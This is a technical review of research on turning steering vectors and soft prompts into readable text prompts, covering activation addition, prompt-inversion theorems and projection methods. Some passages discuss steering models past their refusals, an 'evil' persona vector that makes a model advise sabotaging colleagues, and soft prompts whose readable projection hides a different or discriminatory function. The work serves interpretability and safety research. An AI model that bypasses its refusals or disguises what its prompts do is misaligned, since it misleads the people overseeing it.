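# Inverting steering vectors into readable text instructions

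## What a steering vector is, and what would count as its inverse

A steering vector is a list of numbers that a researcher adds to a language model's internal activations as it runs, to change how it behaves. One vector makes the model flatter its user, and another makes it answer in German. The method needs no retraining. It also bypasses the prompt, so the instruction, if it can be called that, is in a form nobody can read. Inverting a steering vector means finding ordinary text that, when put in the prompt, brings the model to a similar internal state, or at least makes it act in a similar way, without editing the activations directly.

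People want a text with the same effect as a steering vector partly to find out what the vector does. A label like "sycophancy" is chosen by the vector's maker, and a sentence with the same effect would be independent evidence about whether the label fits. People also want to know whether any prompt could produce the effect. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, suspected that sometimes none could. They imagine a model that has learned to imitate eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians. Since it never saw an eloquent mathematician, there "may exist no prompt" that gets eloquent mathematics out of it, while a vector might activate both abilities together. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, ask the same question about safety. Researchers often steer a model past its refusals and take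 this as a sign that its safety training is brittle. But a chat user can only enter text, so if no text has the vector's effect, the demonstration is little evidence of what that user could do.

### From text to activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) gives an example with illustrative figures. The word "cat" becomes token 1777, and a lookup table turns that number into a vector, a long list of numbers starting with 0.41 and ending with 0.97. In GPT-2-XL, an older and fairly small model, the list has 1,600 entries. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and a last step turns the result into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, including "sleeps" and "jumps". The model picks one token, adds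 it to the text and repeats the process.

Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so that the vector at a later word can take in something from "cat". A multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part overwrites what came in. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, writes the two steps, with some simplification, as:

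h′ = h + attention(h and the positions before it)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream. An activation is the value of this sum at one layer and one token position, so a 50-token prompt in a 26-layer model produces about 1,300 activations, each with thousands of entries. Activations that come from text alone, with no intervention, are called natural activations. Steering works because later layers add to the sum rather than replace it, so whatever a researcher adds at layer 10 is still in the sum at layer 11 and above.

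Steering also relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model stores concepts as directions in activation space, with the distance along a direction indicating how strongly the concept is present. Braun reviews the evidence and judges that the strong version, in which all or nearly all concepts are stored this way, is almost certainly false. Some concepts do seem to be stored in approximately this way, closely enough for steering to be useful.

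### Building the vector and adding it

If a model represents a concept as a direction in its activations, subtracting the activations for contrasting prompts should find that direction. Turner and colleagues ran a model on the words "Love" and "Hate", recorded the activations at the same layer, and subtracted those for "Hate" from those for "Love". The model normally continued the prompt "I hate you because" with an insult, but when they added the difference to its activations, it continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

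A single pair is a noisy source, since "Love" and "Hate" differ in more than sentiment. The recipe that became standard comes from Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, who average over hundreds of pairs. Both members of a pair contain the same multiple-choice question. One ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, the other with the letter of the opposite answer, and the activation comes from the position of that letter:

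v = average over all questions of [ a(question, behaviour answer) − a(question, opposite answer) ]

Whatever the two texts share cancels out. To apply the vector v, one replaces the activation h at a chosen layer with h + αv, where α is the steering strength. A positive α pushes the model towards the behaviour, and a negative α pushes it away. For example, when a user wants to eat only dessert, adding a sycophancy vector at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B with a strength of 2 produces a reply calling this a great idea, while a strength of −2 produces a reply that declines to recommend the diet. Larger strengths damage the text. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* that researchers usually have to search for a workable strength for each vector.

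The formula h + αv does not specify the token positions at which to add the vector, and practice varies. Panickssery and colleagues add it at every position after the user's prompt. Mishra and colleagues define steering as adding it at every position, including the prompt. Akar adds it at four layers, and only at the few formatting tokens that a chat system inserts between the user's message and the model's answer. Bao and colleagues train vectors that act only on a few prompt tokens, and Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, find that steering just the final prompt token often keeps much of the effect. These are different interventions even when the vector is the same, so there is no reason to expect one text to reproduce them all.

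A vector's label is also an unreliable guide to what the vector does. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) kept the intervention fixed and changed only the texts and positions from which they took the activations. Vectors from the last token of a prompt requesting the behaviour had an average success rate of 0.476 across three models, compared with 0.198 for vectors averaged over the tokens of answers that already show the behaviour. Two "emoji" vectors can therefore be rather different, and "use lots of emoji" may be a good inverse of one but not the other.

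### A difference is not a state

A prompt produces a complete activation at every layer and position. A steering vector v is the difference between two activations, so the question of which prompt produces v has no answer until we specify a starting activation, much as "two kilometres north" doesn't identify an address without a starting point.

To define the inverse of a steering vector v, a researcher has to fix a base prompt, one or more layers, the token positions and the strength α. The target is then the steered activation, which is the base prompt's own activation at those layers and positions plus αv. An inverse is a text that, when added to the base prompt, brings the unsteered activations to or near this target. The choice of positions matters because added text shifts later tokens, so the twelfth token before the addition and the twelfth token after it would usually be different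 words. Akar avoids this problem by reading the formatting tokens that come directly before the answer in every chat prompt. The target also changes with the user's question, because it includes the base prompt's activation, so a text that works for one question may fail for the next.

Prompts also differ from constant steering vectors in that their effect varies in size from token to token, while a constant vector pushes equally hard at every token. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measure a prompt's effect by taking a response that a model wrote under an instruction, computing its activations with and without the instruction, and subtracting. Prompting would be equivalent to steering with a constant vector if this difference had the same direction and size at every token, but its size varies widely. An instruction to be sycophantic shifts the activations of Llama-3.2-3B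 strongly at some tokens and barely at all at others, and the same held for the other behaviours and models they examined. We should therefore expect a text that matches a constant vector well at one token to match it poorly at some of the others.

Zhu and Zhu partly connect prompting and steering. A prompt adds new tokens for later ones to attend to, whereas steering alters existing tokens. For a single attention head at a single layer, with the rest of the context frozen, they prove that shifting one existing token can give exactly the same output as adding a prompt token. The main condition is that some change to a token must alter how much attention it draws without altering the content it passes on. This is encouraging, but the theorem starts from a prompt and finds a matching shift. Inverting a vector requires finding a prompt that matches a given shift, and prompts can only be made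 of whole tokens. Zhu and Zhu also don't claim that the equivalence holds for a full model.

### Three grades of match

The strictest standard is an exact state match, in which a prompt without steering produces activations equal to the steered ones at the chosen layer and positions. Mishra and colleagues prove that such a prompt almost surely does not exist for vectors made by the averaging recipe.

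An approximate state match requires only that the activations come close to the target. It is sensible to compare the remaining distance with the length of αv, which is how far the base prompt's activations are from the target before any text is added. A candidate that ends up further away than that is a worse match than adding no text.

A behaviour match compares outputs and ignores activations. For example, one can sample answers from the steered model and the prompted model and check how often each answers in German. The prompt must reproduce what the vector actually does, even where that differs from what its maker intended. Braun reports that steering often has no effect on particular inputs, or even the opposite of the intended effect, so an instruction that worked every time would outperform the vector without quite matching it. Behaviour is also coarse evidence, because many texts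 will get a model to answer in German, and most of them probably reveal nothing about this particular vector. A state match is more specific, but it does not guarantee the same behaviour, because activations can agree at one position while later tokens attend to other positions where the two runs differ.

An approximate match also needs a measure of closeness, and two are common. Squared distance adds up the squared differences between corresponding entries. Cosine similarity depends only on direction; it is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The two measures can give sharply conflicting results, as a toy model with two numbers per activation shows. If the base prompt gives h = (3, 1), and v = (0, 2) is added with a strength of 1, the target is (3, 3).

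| Input | Activation | Distance to target | Cosine with v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base prompt alone | (3, 1) | 2 | 0.32 |
| Base prompt with text A | (3, 2.5) | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| Base prompt with text B | (0, 3) | 3 | 1 |
| Base prompt, steered | (3, 3) | 0 | 0.71 |

Text A is closer to the target, but text B has the higher cosine with v. B gets its perfect cosine by setting the first number to zero, even though v never changes that number and it might hold, for instance, the subject of the user's question. This leaves B further from the target than the base prompt with nothing added, while the steered activation itself scores only 0.71. The cosine is misleading here because it compares a state with a difference. Comparing differences with differences reverses the ranking, since A shifts h by (0, 1.5), exactly parallel to v, while B shifts it by (−3, 2), for a cosine of 0.55. Even this corrected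 cosine ignores the size of the shift, so a text that moved h only to (3, 1.01) would also score a perfect 1.

Akar has some evidence that the choice matters. In searches for short texts to reproduce a German vector in the model Gemma-2-2B, texts found by minimising squared distance produced German answers on 86.7% of 30 test prompts. Texts found by targeting a set cosine with the vector did so on 53.3% when the search used the same token positions, and on 40.0% when it used only the last prompt token. The gap is large, though this is only one vector in one small model.

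### What "readable" means

A search procedure may try many thousands of candidate texts and cannot ask a person about each, so researchers let a language model stand in. They compute the text's cross-entropy, which is the average, over its T tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave each token in view of those before it:

L = −(1/T) × Σ log p(w_t | w_1, …, w_{t−1})

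Perplexity is e raised to the power L. A perplexity of 40 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely tokens. Short prompts normally have higher perplexity than long documents. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, report an average cross-entropy of 3.7 for 12-token snippets of the Pile, a large collection of text, with a standard deviation of 1.1. A typical snippet therefore has a perplexity of about 40, and a snippet one standard deviation above the mean cross-entropy has a perplexity of about 121.

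High perplexity is a fairly good sign of gibberish, but low perplexity is much weaker evidence that a text makes sense. When Thompson and colleagues searched for texts after which a model would predict the word "dog", one result was "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your". Its perplexity is 91, well within the normal range, yet no one would write it. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) examined text that models wrote under steering, prompting and fine-tuning, and found a rank correlation of zero between perplexity and judged fluency. Part of the reason is that a model stuck repeating "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" is highly predictable, while a graceful and unusual line about a sock sliding across a drawer is not. Counting how many of the words in a text are distinct tracked judged fluency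 far better, with a correlation of 0.81.

*ContextBench* (2025), by contrast, found a rank correlation of 0.94 between low cross-entropy and people's ratings of the fluency of altered sentences in short stories. The two findings are probably compatible. Sentences altered to fit a story fail mostly by becoming garbled, which raises cross-entropy, whereas steered models also fail by looping, which lowers it. An optimiser that searches for odd prompts may produce other kinds of failure. In *ADAPT* (2026), a study of prompts that activate a chosen internal feature, adding a fluency penalty to the search barely changed ratings of the prompts' interpretability.

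*Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) notes, in a discussion of garbled messages, that a sentence can be fluent and still have the wrong meaning. Suppose a search for the inverse of a German vector returned a fluent English sentence about the weather in Bern, and the model answered in German when prompted with it. The sentence would be a readable inverse because it is a fluent prompt with the right effect, but it would not tell a reader that the vector means "answer in German". A perplexity score would not reveal this problem, so someone has to read the text alongside the outputs and judge whether the text accounts for them.

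## Recovering the exact prompt from activations, and why it fails after steering

One way to look for an exact state match is to assume that some prompt produced the steered activations and try to recover it. In *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that the activations a prompt produces almost always determine that prompt, and they give an algorithm, SipIt, that recovers it exactly, token by token. When Mishra and colleagues tried SipIt on steered activations, it failed at the first token every time.

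### Different prompts, different activations

Nikolaou and colleagues prove that two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at their last token. "Almost surely" means with probability 1 over the random weights from which training starts. The function from prompts to last-token activations is therefore almost surely injective, meaning that it never gives the same output for two different inputs. This holds even though some steps in a transformer discard information. Normalisation, for example, rescales each vector to a standard size and so loses its original length.

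The proof takes two different prompts, s and s′, and treats the distance between their activations as a function of the model's weights θ:

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

Here r is the activation at the last token, so h(θ) is zero only for weights that give both prompts the same r. A transformer consists of additions, multiplications, exponentials and other real-analytic operations, so h is also real-analytic, meaning that it equals a power series near any point. Such a function is either zero for all possible weights or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve on paper has no area. A single set of weights that separates the two prompts rules out the first case. If the prompts end in different tokens, we can switch off everything except the token embeddings and give those two tokens different embeddings. If they differ only earlier, we can set an attention head to copy the first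 differing token to the end.

Random weights have zero probability of landing in a set with no volume. Only finitely many prompts fit in a context window, so the result covers all pairs of prompts at once. Training preserves this result because gradient descent cannot flatten a region of weights that has volume into one that has none. Someone can still deliberately build a model with collisions, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding.

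Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions in trained models, counting two activations as colliding if they were less than 0.000001 apart. They compared the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the final layer. They then took the ten prompts with the closest activations and added every token in the vocabulary to each. They found no collisions among the resulting pairs, over 343 billion per model.

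### SipIt, one token at a time

SipIt relies on a language model's activation at any position depending only on the tokens up to that position. Suppose the vocabulary contains only a, b and c, and the unknown prompt is "a b". SipIt runs each of the three tokens through the model and compares the resulting activations with the one recorded at position 1. Only a matches. It then runs "a a", "a b" and "a c" and finds that only "a b" matches the activation recorded at position 2. Repeating this for each later position recovers a prompt of any length.

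For a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of size |V|, this takes at most T × |V| trials, whereas trying every possible prompt would take |V|ᵀ. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so a 20-token prompt needs at most a million trials instead of roughly 10⁹⁴. SipIt usually needs far fewer, because it uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's activations in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying tokens in random order also worked, but took over an hour. PEZ, a gradient method for finding prompts made of real tokens, took longer still and recovered nothing.

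Another team has reproduced the result. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) ran the released code on 100 ten-token prompts from web pages and recovered them all, at 0.65 seconds per token. With their own, slower method, a correct match was easy to tell from a wrong one. The total squared error between the recovered and recorded activations stayed around 10⁻¹¹ for correctly recovered prompts, and a single wrong token raised it by about ten orders of magnitude.

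SipIt needs the activations at every position of a layer. In principle, the activation at the last position determines the whole prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues have no efficient way to recover the prompt from it alone. SipIt still finds the right token at a position if the error in the activation is less than half the distance between the two closest candidate tokens' activations. On copies of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to 4 bits, it recovered all the test prompts after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary at each position.

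### Why no prompt lands exactly on a steered activation

SipIt can recover a prompt from an activation only if some prompt produces that activation, and injectivity doesn't guarantee this. For example, doubling never sends two whole numbers to the same result, but no whole number doubles to 7. A function is surjective onto a set if it reaches every member of that set. Mishra and colleagues ask whether the map from prompts to activations is surjective onto the steered activations, and prove that it almost surely misses them.

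There are only finitely many prompts, so the activations they produce are isolated points in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Intuitively, adding a steering vector to one of these points will almost certainly move it to a point that no prompt produces.

For a vector drawn at random, the proof is nearly the same as before. In simplified form, the squared distance between a steered activation for prompt s and a natural activation for prompt s′ is

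g(θ, v) = ‖r(s′; θ) − (r(s; θ) + v)‖²

The function g is real-analytic in the weights and the vector v together. When v is zero, g reduces to h, which is not zero everywhere, so the set where g is zero has zero volume and the probability of an exact match is zero.

Real steering vectors are not random, however. A difference-of-means vector depends on the same weights as the prompts' activations, so adding it to one activation could conceivably produce another prompt's activation. Mishra and colleagues note that the vector is a sum and difference of activations, so it is also a real-analytic function of the weights. They then need to find only one set of weights without such a collision. One of their constructions switches off everything except the position embeddings, so that an activation depends only on the prompt's length. A collision would then require all the prompts that show the behaviour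 to have one particular length and all the contrasting prompts to have another.

They exclude such cases by assuming that each side has at least two prompts, that prompt lengths vary, and that no position has the same token in every prompt on one side. They regard the last two assumptions as true of all practical datasets. Taken literally, the last one is false for chat models, since every chat prompt opens with the same formatting tokens. I suspect the problem is with the wording and not the theorem.

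The proof uses the assumption in the case where s and s′ end in different tokens. The argument for that case fails only if every prompt on one side ends in the last token of s and every prompt on the other side ends in the last token of s′, which shared formatting does not cause.

The requirement of at least two prompts per side excludes Turner and colleagues' "Love" minus "Hate" vector, which they made from a single pair. Adding this vector with a strength of 1 to the activation for "Hate" gives a("Hate") + a("Love") − a("Hate") = a("Love"), so the steered activation exactly matches the activation for a readable prompt, "Love".

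Mishra and colleagues' last theorem covers vectors like this one, which are constructed to match a natural activation. They prove that even if a vector produces a collision at one token, the two runs almost surely differ at the next. The vector equals the difference between the two prompts' activations at the first position, and a second collision would require exactly the same difference at the second position. In the example, the layers below the steering layer still hold "Hate", and the next token can attend to them.

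### A persona vector as a test case

Mishra and colleagues tested this on three small chat models (Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B), using ten prompts for each of two vectors. Subtracting the first, a refusal vector, makes a model refuse less. The second was a persona vector for an "evil" character, which they added at the middle layer with a strength of 1 or 2, depending on the model.

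One of the persona prompts asked how to advise someone who wants to get ahead quickly in their career. Without steering, Llama recommended clear goals, new skills and a strong network. With the persona vector, it recommended sabotaging anyone who got in the way and not wasting time on mediocre people. SipIt recovered the question exactly from the unsteered activations but recovered nothing from the steered ones, because no token in the vocabulary gave an activation close to the target, even at the first position. The results were the same for every prompt, with both vectors and on all three models.

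Mishra and colleagues then accepted the nearest token at each position, however far away it was. For the career question, this returned the original question word for word, and the model's answer covered goals, skills and networks. The method also recovered most of the other prompts exactly, and the rest with small changes. Raising the steering strength did not bring other tokens closer.

The failure at the first token is weaker evidence than it may seem. Nothing precedes the first token, so there is only one natural activation per vocabulary entry at that position, or about 128,000 for Llama. SipIt also assumes that the unknown prompt is as long as the original and aligns the two position by position. Someone trying to get this behaviour with text would put something like "You are a ruthless careerist" before the question, but the search excludes all such prompts.

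A little algebra also makes the return of the original question less surprising. Let h_t be the activation with the original token t at some position, and h_w the activation with another token w in its place. The target is h_t + αv, and w is closer to it than t only if

‖h_w − h_t‖² < 2α v·(h_w − h_t)

Swapping t for w has to move the activation along v without moving it far in any other direction. Replacing "career" with another word changes the topic much more than the speaker's character. Mishra and colleagues conclude that steering causes unnatural shifts that no other prompt can imitate. But we would expect recovery to fail for any vector that represents a manner of speaking rather than a particular word, even if a longer prompt could imitate it.

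They also made some preliminary attempts without the equal-length assumption, mostly with the refusal vector:

| Method | What it searched for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites a prompt to improve its results | A text prompt that reproduces the steered answer | Prompts that quoted part of the answer and asked for it back; neither the answers nor the activations matched |
| Copying | No search: the prompt contained the steered answer and an instruction to copy it | Llama-3.2-1B copied it word for word, but the activations differed |
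| Prefix tuning | A soft prompt of 1 to 15 learned vectors | No match in the answers, either with the soft prompt or with the nearest real tokens |

The copying result is the most informative because it shows that a model can produce exactly the same words from different activations. The prefix-tuning result is harder to interpret. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that the counting argument does not apply to soft prompts, because they can vary continuously. The failure may reflect a weak search as much as any property of steering.

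### What an exact miss leaves open

The counting argument applies to almost any shift, however small. Adding a random vector a billionth of the usual length would also move an activation off the set of natural ones, without changing the model's behaviour. The theorems therefore don't show whether a short sentence could imitate a given steering vector almost perfectly or no text could imitate it at all. Mishra and colleagues sometimes go further and write that no real prompt exhibits the steered behaviour, but this does not follow from their proof, which has no bearing on behaviour. Akar's short texts, which made Gemma-2-2B answer in German much as a steering vector did, are a counterexample to any such general claim.

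A steered activation that no prompt reproduces exactly may still have a prompt that comes close. Fractions, for example, are countable, and a number picked at random is almost surely not a fraction, but there are fractions as close to it as we like. Prompts of a given length offer no such guarantee, because there are only finitely many of them. Llama-3.2-1B has about 10¹⁰² possible 20-token prompts. Its activations have 2,048 entries, and a grid with just two values per entry would already have about 10⁶¹⁶ points. Short prompts therefore cannot come close to every point in activation space. Whether they come close to a particular steered activation is an empirical question, which Mishra and colleagues leave for future work.

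Some evidence suggests that steering can push activations far from those the model produces naturally. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes experiments with questions such as what day comes four days after Monday. The researchers fitted a curved surface to the model's natural activations for the days of the week. Moving along this surface shifted the model's answer smoothly from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Ordinary steering, which moves in a straight line, took the activations far from the surface and made the answer jump between days that are not adjacent. The tasks are small and have an unusually orderly structure, so it is unclear how far the finding extends to something like a persona.

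A result for single attention heads is more encouraging. Zhu and Zhu construct their shift to exactly replace an added prompt token for one particular later token. They show that the match still holds if that token's query, the vector that determines where it attends, changes in all but one or two dimensions. For other queries, the error grows at most in proportion to their distance from those for which the match is exact. However, longer prompts generally made the match worse in their experiments, and instructions are rarely one token long.

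### Rounding

All these proofs treat weights and activations as real numbers with unlimited precision, but computers round them. von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, points out that rounding restricts the possible weights to a finite grid, so arguments about sets with no volume no longer strictly apply. Coarse enough rounding can also make two different activations identical.

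In practice, prompts collide only when activations are rounded very coarsely. Von Strauss tested prompts from a pool of 100,000 texts on Llama 3 and Qwen models and found no collisions at normal precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but a few at 4 bits. Nikolaou and colleagues found none with 4-bit rounding, but they rounded the weights rather than the activations. Rounding the weights produces a slightly different model whose activations can still take finely spaced values, whereas rounding the activations merges neighbouring values.

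Mishra and colleagues say that their theorems do not cover rounding, but they repeated the SipIt experiment on a 4-bit version of Llama-3.2-1B and got similar results. Processing many candidates together causes tiny numerical differences, so they counted a token as a match if its distance was roughly a tenth or less of the runner-up's. Steered activations failed even this looser test, so rounding seems unlikely to produce an exact match at the precision people normally use.

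### Steering and prompting as belief updates

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, take a view that is much friendlier to inversion. They model a language model as having a degree of belief in a concept, such as a persona. Examples in the prompt act as evidence for the concept, and steering changes the prior, the degree of belief before any evidence. On a logarithmic scale the two effects simply add up:

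log odds of the concept = b + aα + γNᵝ

Here b is the starting point, α is the steering strength, N is the number of examples in the prompt, and a and γ measure how much the steering and the examples contribute. The exponent β is below 1 because each further example adds less than the one before.

They tested this mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, asking whether various statements were something it would say. Each prompt contained up to 128 earlier questions with answers that fitted a persona, and they steered the model towards or away from the same persona at various strengths. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities at strengths they hadn't used to fit it.

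If the formula is right, steering with strength α has the same effect as N examples when aα = γNᵝ. For example, if a = 2, γ = 1 and β = 0.5, a strength of 1 has the same effect as 4 examples, and a strength of 2 has the same effect as 16. The formula therefore shows how many examples would match the steered behaviour, at least for one yes-or-no question about one concept. Even then, it breaks down at large strengths and fits averages better than individual answers. Steering also had no clear effect on some models, including Phi-4-mini.

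Mishra and colleagues call this a useful abstraction but deny that the two methods are equivalent inside the model. In their experiments, prompts filled with examples could produce similar behaviour, but they moved the activations farther from the steered ones. This is evidence against an approximate state match for those prompts. It is weaker evidence against the belief-update view, because a long run of examples changes an activation in many ways unrelated to the concept. A fairer test would measure only the movement along the steering vector.

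The two results are compatible because Bigelow and colleagues predict only the probability of an answer, and many different activations can give the same probability. Their work makes it more plausible that some text produces the right behaviour, but not that this text would put the model in the steered state.

### Prompts push harder at some tokens

Part of the gap between the two states arises because a prompt's effect varies from token to token and a constant vector's does not. To close it, Heyman and Vandeputte built what they call prompt steering replacement models, which keep a single direction z but compute a separate strength for each token from its activation h:

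h_new = h + α · max(0, w·h + c) · z

The training data are responses the model wrote when given an instruction. Training adjusts w, c and z to bring the new activations as close as possible to those the instruction produces.

On three persona traits in Llama-3.2-3B, with text coherence held at 80 out of 100, this method achieved an average trait score of 91.1, compared with 46.1 for an ordinary difference-of-means vector. A constant vector trained towards the same target scored 79.3, so varying the strength accounts for only part of the gain.

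Heyman and Vandeputte also measured how far each kind of steering leaves the model from its prompted state, divided by the shift that the prompt causes. An unsteered model scores 1. Methods that steer at a single layer scored above 1 at that layer, so they imitated the prompt worse there than no steering at all, but they scored below 1 in later layers. Replacement models that act at every layer did much better, and from about layer 10 onwards they came closer to the prompted state than differently worded instructions for the same trait did.

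A score above 1 does not quite rule out an approximate state match, because inversion should compare the gap with the vector's shift rather than the prompt's. Suppose a prompt shifts an activation by 1 unit and a vector shifts it by 2.5 units in the same direction. The gap of 1.5 is larger than the prompt's shift, so the vector imitates the prompt poorly. But the gap is only 60% of the vector's shift, so adding the prompt still brings the model closer to the steered state than adding nothing. Later layers look like a better place to search for such a match, since the model seems to undo some of the difference by then.

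For several formatting instructions, training barely reduced the error. Heyman and Vandeputte take this as a sign that the effect of these instructions does not lie along any single direction. If so, no single steering vector could reproduce it, even with a separate strength for each token.

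## Turning learned prompt vectors into words

The oldest evidence on whether useful vectors can be put into words comes from soft prompts, which are sequences of learned vectors placed before a model's input. Soft prompts should be easier to read than steering vectors because they occupy the same slots as ordinary token embeddings, while steering vectors act partway through the model, where no word enters directly. Looking up the nearest word to each vector has still proved unreliable. Getting a model to describe the vectors works better, though the descriptions usually have less effect than the vectors themselves.

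### Training a soft prompt and looking up its nearest words

Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, introduced the standard training method. Suppose we want a model to label film reviews as positive or negative. We put, say, 20 vectors in front of each review, run the model and check how much probability it gives to the correct label. Gradient descent then adjusts the vectors, and only the vectors, to raise that probability:

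P* = the P that minimises the average of −log p(correct label | P, review)

The entries of P can be any numbers, whereas every token in an ordinary 20-token prompt must come from the vocabulary. On a benchmark of eight language-understanding tasks, this freedom let soft prompts for the largest, 11-billion-parameter T5 model do as well as retraining the whole model.

The simplest way to turn the learned prompt P into text is nearest-word projection, which replaces each vector with the token whose embedding is most similar to it. Lester and colleagues used cosine similarity and found that the five tokens nearest to a given vector were usually closely related, such as "entirely", "completely", "totally", "altogether" and "100%". The tokens nearest to random vectors were not related in this way. Prompts for a set of yes-or-no questions often had "science" and "technology" among their nearest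 tokens, and about a fifth of those questions were on nature and science. But the words did not form anything like an instruction when read in order.

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that the nearest words can also be fluent and wrong. They trained soft prompts to solve one task while projecting to a text of their choice, by adding a penalty for straying from that text:

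loss = task loss + γ · ‖P − E(target text)‖² / L

Here E(target text) is the list of embeddings of the target's tokens, L is their number, and γ, usually 0.01, weights the penalty. The experiments used GPT-2 Large on five text classification tasks. The 62 targets were instructions for unrelated tasks and random sentences from the Pile. On four of the classification tasks, the projected text had at least 94% word overlap with the target, and accuracy fell by 2% or less compared with an unconstrained soft prompt of the same length. On the fifth, which sorts questions by the type of answer they need, the overlap was 86% and accuracy fell by 2.3%.

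One of these soft prompts classified news articles with 89.2% accuracy, slightly above the average for unconstrained prompts, yet projected word for word to an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another rated film reviews and projected to a line of C++ code. Khashabi and colleagues also tried correct descriptions of each task as targets. These lowered accuracy by about 1.5%, much the same as the irrelevant targets did, so keeping a working soft prompt close to a true description was no easier than keeping it close to a false one.

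This happens because many vectors share a nearest word. Suppose embeddings have two entries, with "good" at (1, 0) and "film" at (0, 1), and similarity is the dot product, as in Khashabi and colleagues' work. A vector (x, y) then projects to "good" whenever x is larger than y. Both (3, 2) and (1, −5) project to "good", but they are very different inputs to the model, and every later layer can magnify the difference. This fits their finding that the accuracy loss shrank from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.2% in the largest.

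Khashabi and colleagues built these prompts to mislead and started each search at the target text, so ordinary soft prompts may well project to words that better describe what they do. The words Lester and colleagues found were at least on topic. But a sensible projection is no longer good evidence of what a soft prompt does. Khashabi and colleagues imagine a company selling a soft prompt for ranking job applicants that projects to a harmless description but discriminates against a minority. In a milder failure, Akar's soft suffix made Gemma-2-2B answer in German but projected to useless words.

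### Searching with real words at every step

Projecting a finished soft prompt to its nearest words usually ruins it, because ordinary training doesn't keep it near them. One could instead project after every training step, but this undoes small steps. Suppose two tokens have embeddings that are single numbers, 0 and 1, and each gradient step adds 0.1 to the vector. If the vector starts at 0, each step moves it to 0.1 and projection returns it to 0, so it never reaches 1.

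Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, solve this with PEZ, the method that recovered nothing when Nikolaou and colleagues compared it with SipIt. PEZ keeps a continuous copy of the prompt, P, alongside the projected one, and repeats three steps:

1. Project P to its nearest tokens, giving P′.
2. Run the model on P′ and compute the gradient of the loss there.
3. Apply that gradient to P.

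In the example, P reaches 0.6 after six steps and the projection switches to the other token. The model receives only real tokens during the search, so the final prompt performs as it did in training.

On GPT-2 Large, a ten-token PEZ prompt raised accuracy on film reviews from 81% without a learned prompt to 88%, compared with 93% for a soft prompt. On news topics, the figures were 58%, 77% and 93%. PEZ's real-token prompts therefore gained a little over half as much accuracy as soft prompts. One of the film-review prompts was "negative vibeThis immatureollywood MandarinollywoodThis energetic screenplay", even though the loss included a fluency penalty. The words are relevant, but they don't form an instruction. Such prompts have some meaning outside the model that produced them, since those found on GPT-2 Large also raised the accuracy of OPT-6.7B, a larger model from another company, from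 59% to 72%.

Pushing harder for readability seems to make prompts less effective. In *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025) added objectives that reward interpretability to PEZ and to RLPrompt, which searches by reinforcement learning. On GPT-2, they found a trade-off between a prompt's interpretability and its task performance.

### Getting the model to describe its own soft prompt

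A soft prompt's vectors may have meaning only in combination, which a word-by-word lookup could not find. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, present InSPEcT, a method that runs the model on the whole soft prompt and copies the activations at one layer. It then runs the same model on a second prompt, which lists descriptions of other tasks, such as "Identify the type of this email: spam or not spam", and ends in a row of placeholder x's. InSPEcT replaces the placeholders' activations with the copied ones, and the model continues the text. If the model has processed the soft prompt as something like a task description, it should write one more description for the list.

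For a film-review soft prompt on Llama 2 7B, one description was "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative". The best descriptions named every class label and had a word overlap of 0.8 to 0.9 with reference descriptions. Descriptions generally became more accurate as the soft prompt did.

Some of the flawed descriptions were still informative about what the soft prompts did, including where that differed from what their makers wanted. One dataset rates film reviews as terrible, bad, neutral, good or great, and soft prompts for it reached only 50–60% accuracy. InSPEcT's descriptions of them often listed just "good", "bad" and "neutral". With soft prompts described this way, the model had trouble with the extremes and called 40% of the "great" reviews "good". In another dataset, certain words happen to predict the answer. When InSPEcT's output mentioned such words, the soft prompt's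 predictions also tended to be biased by them.

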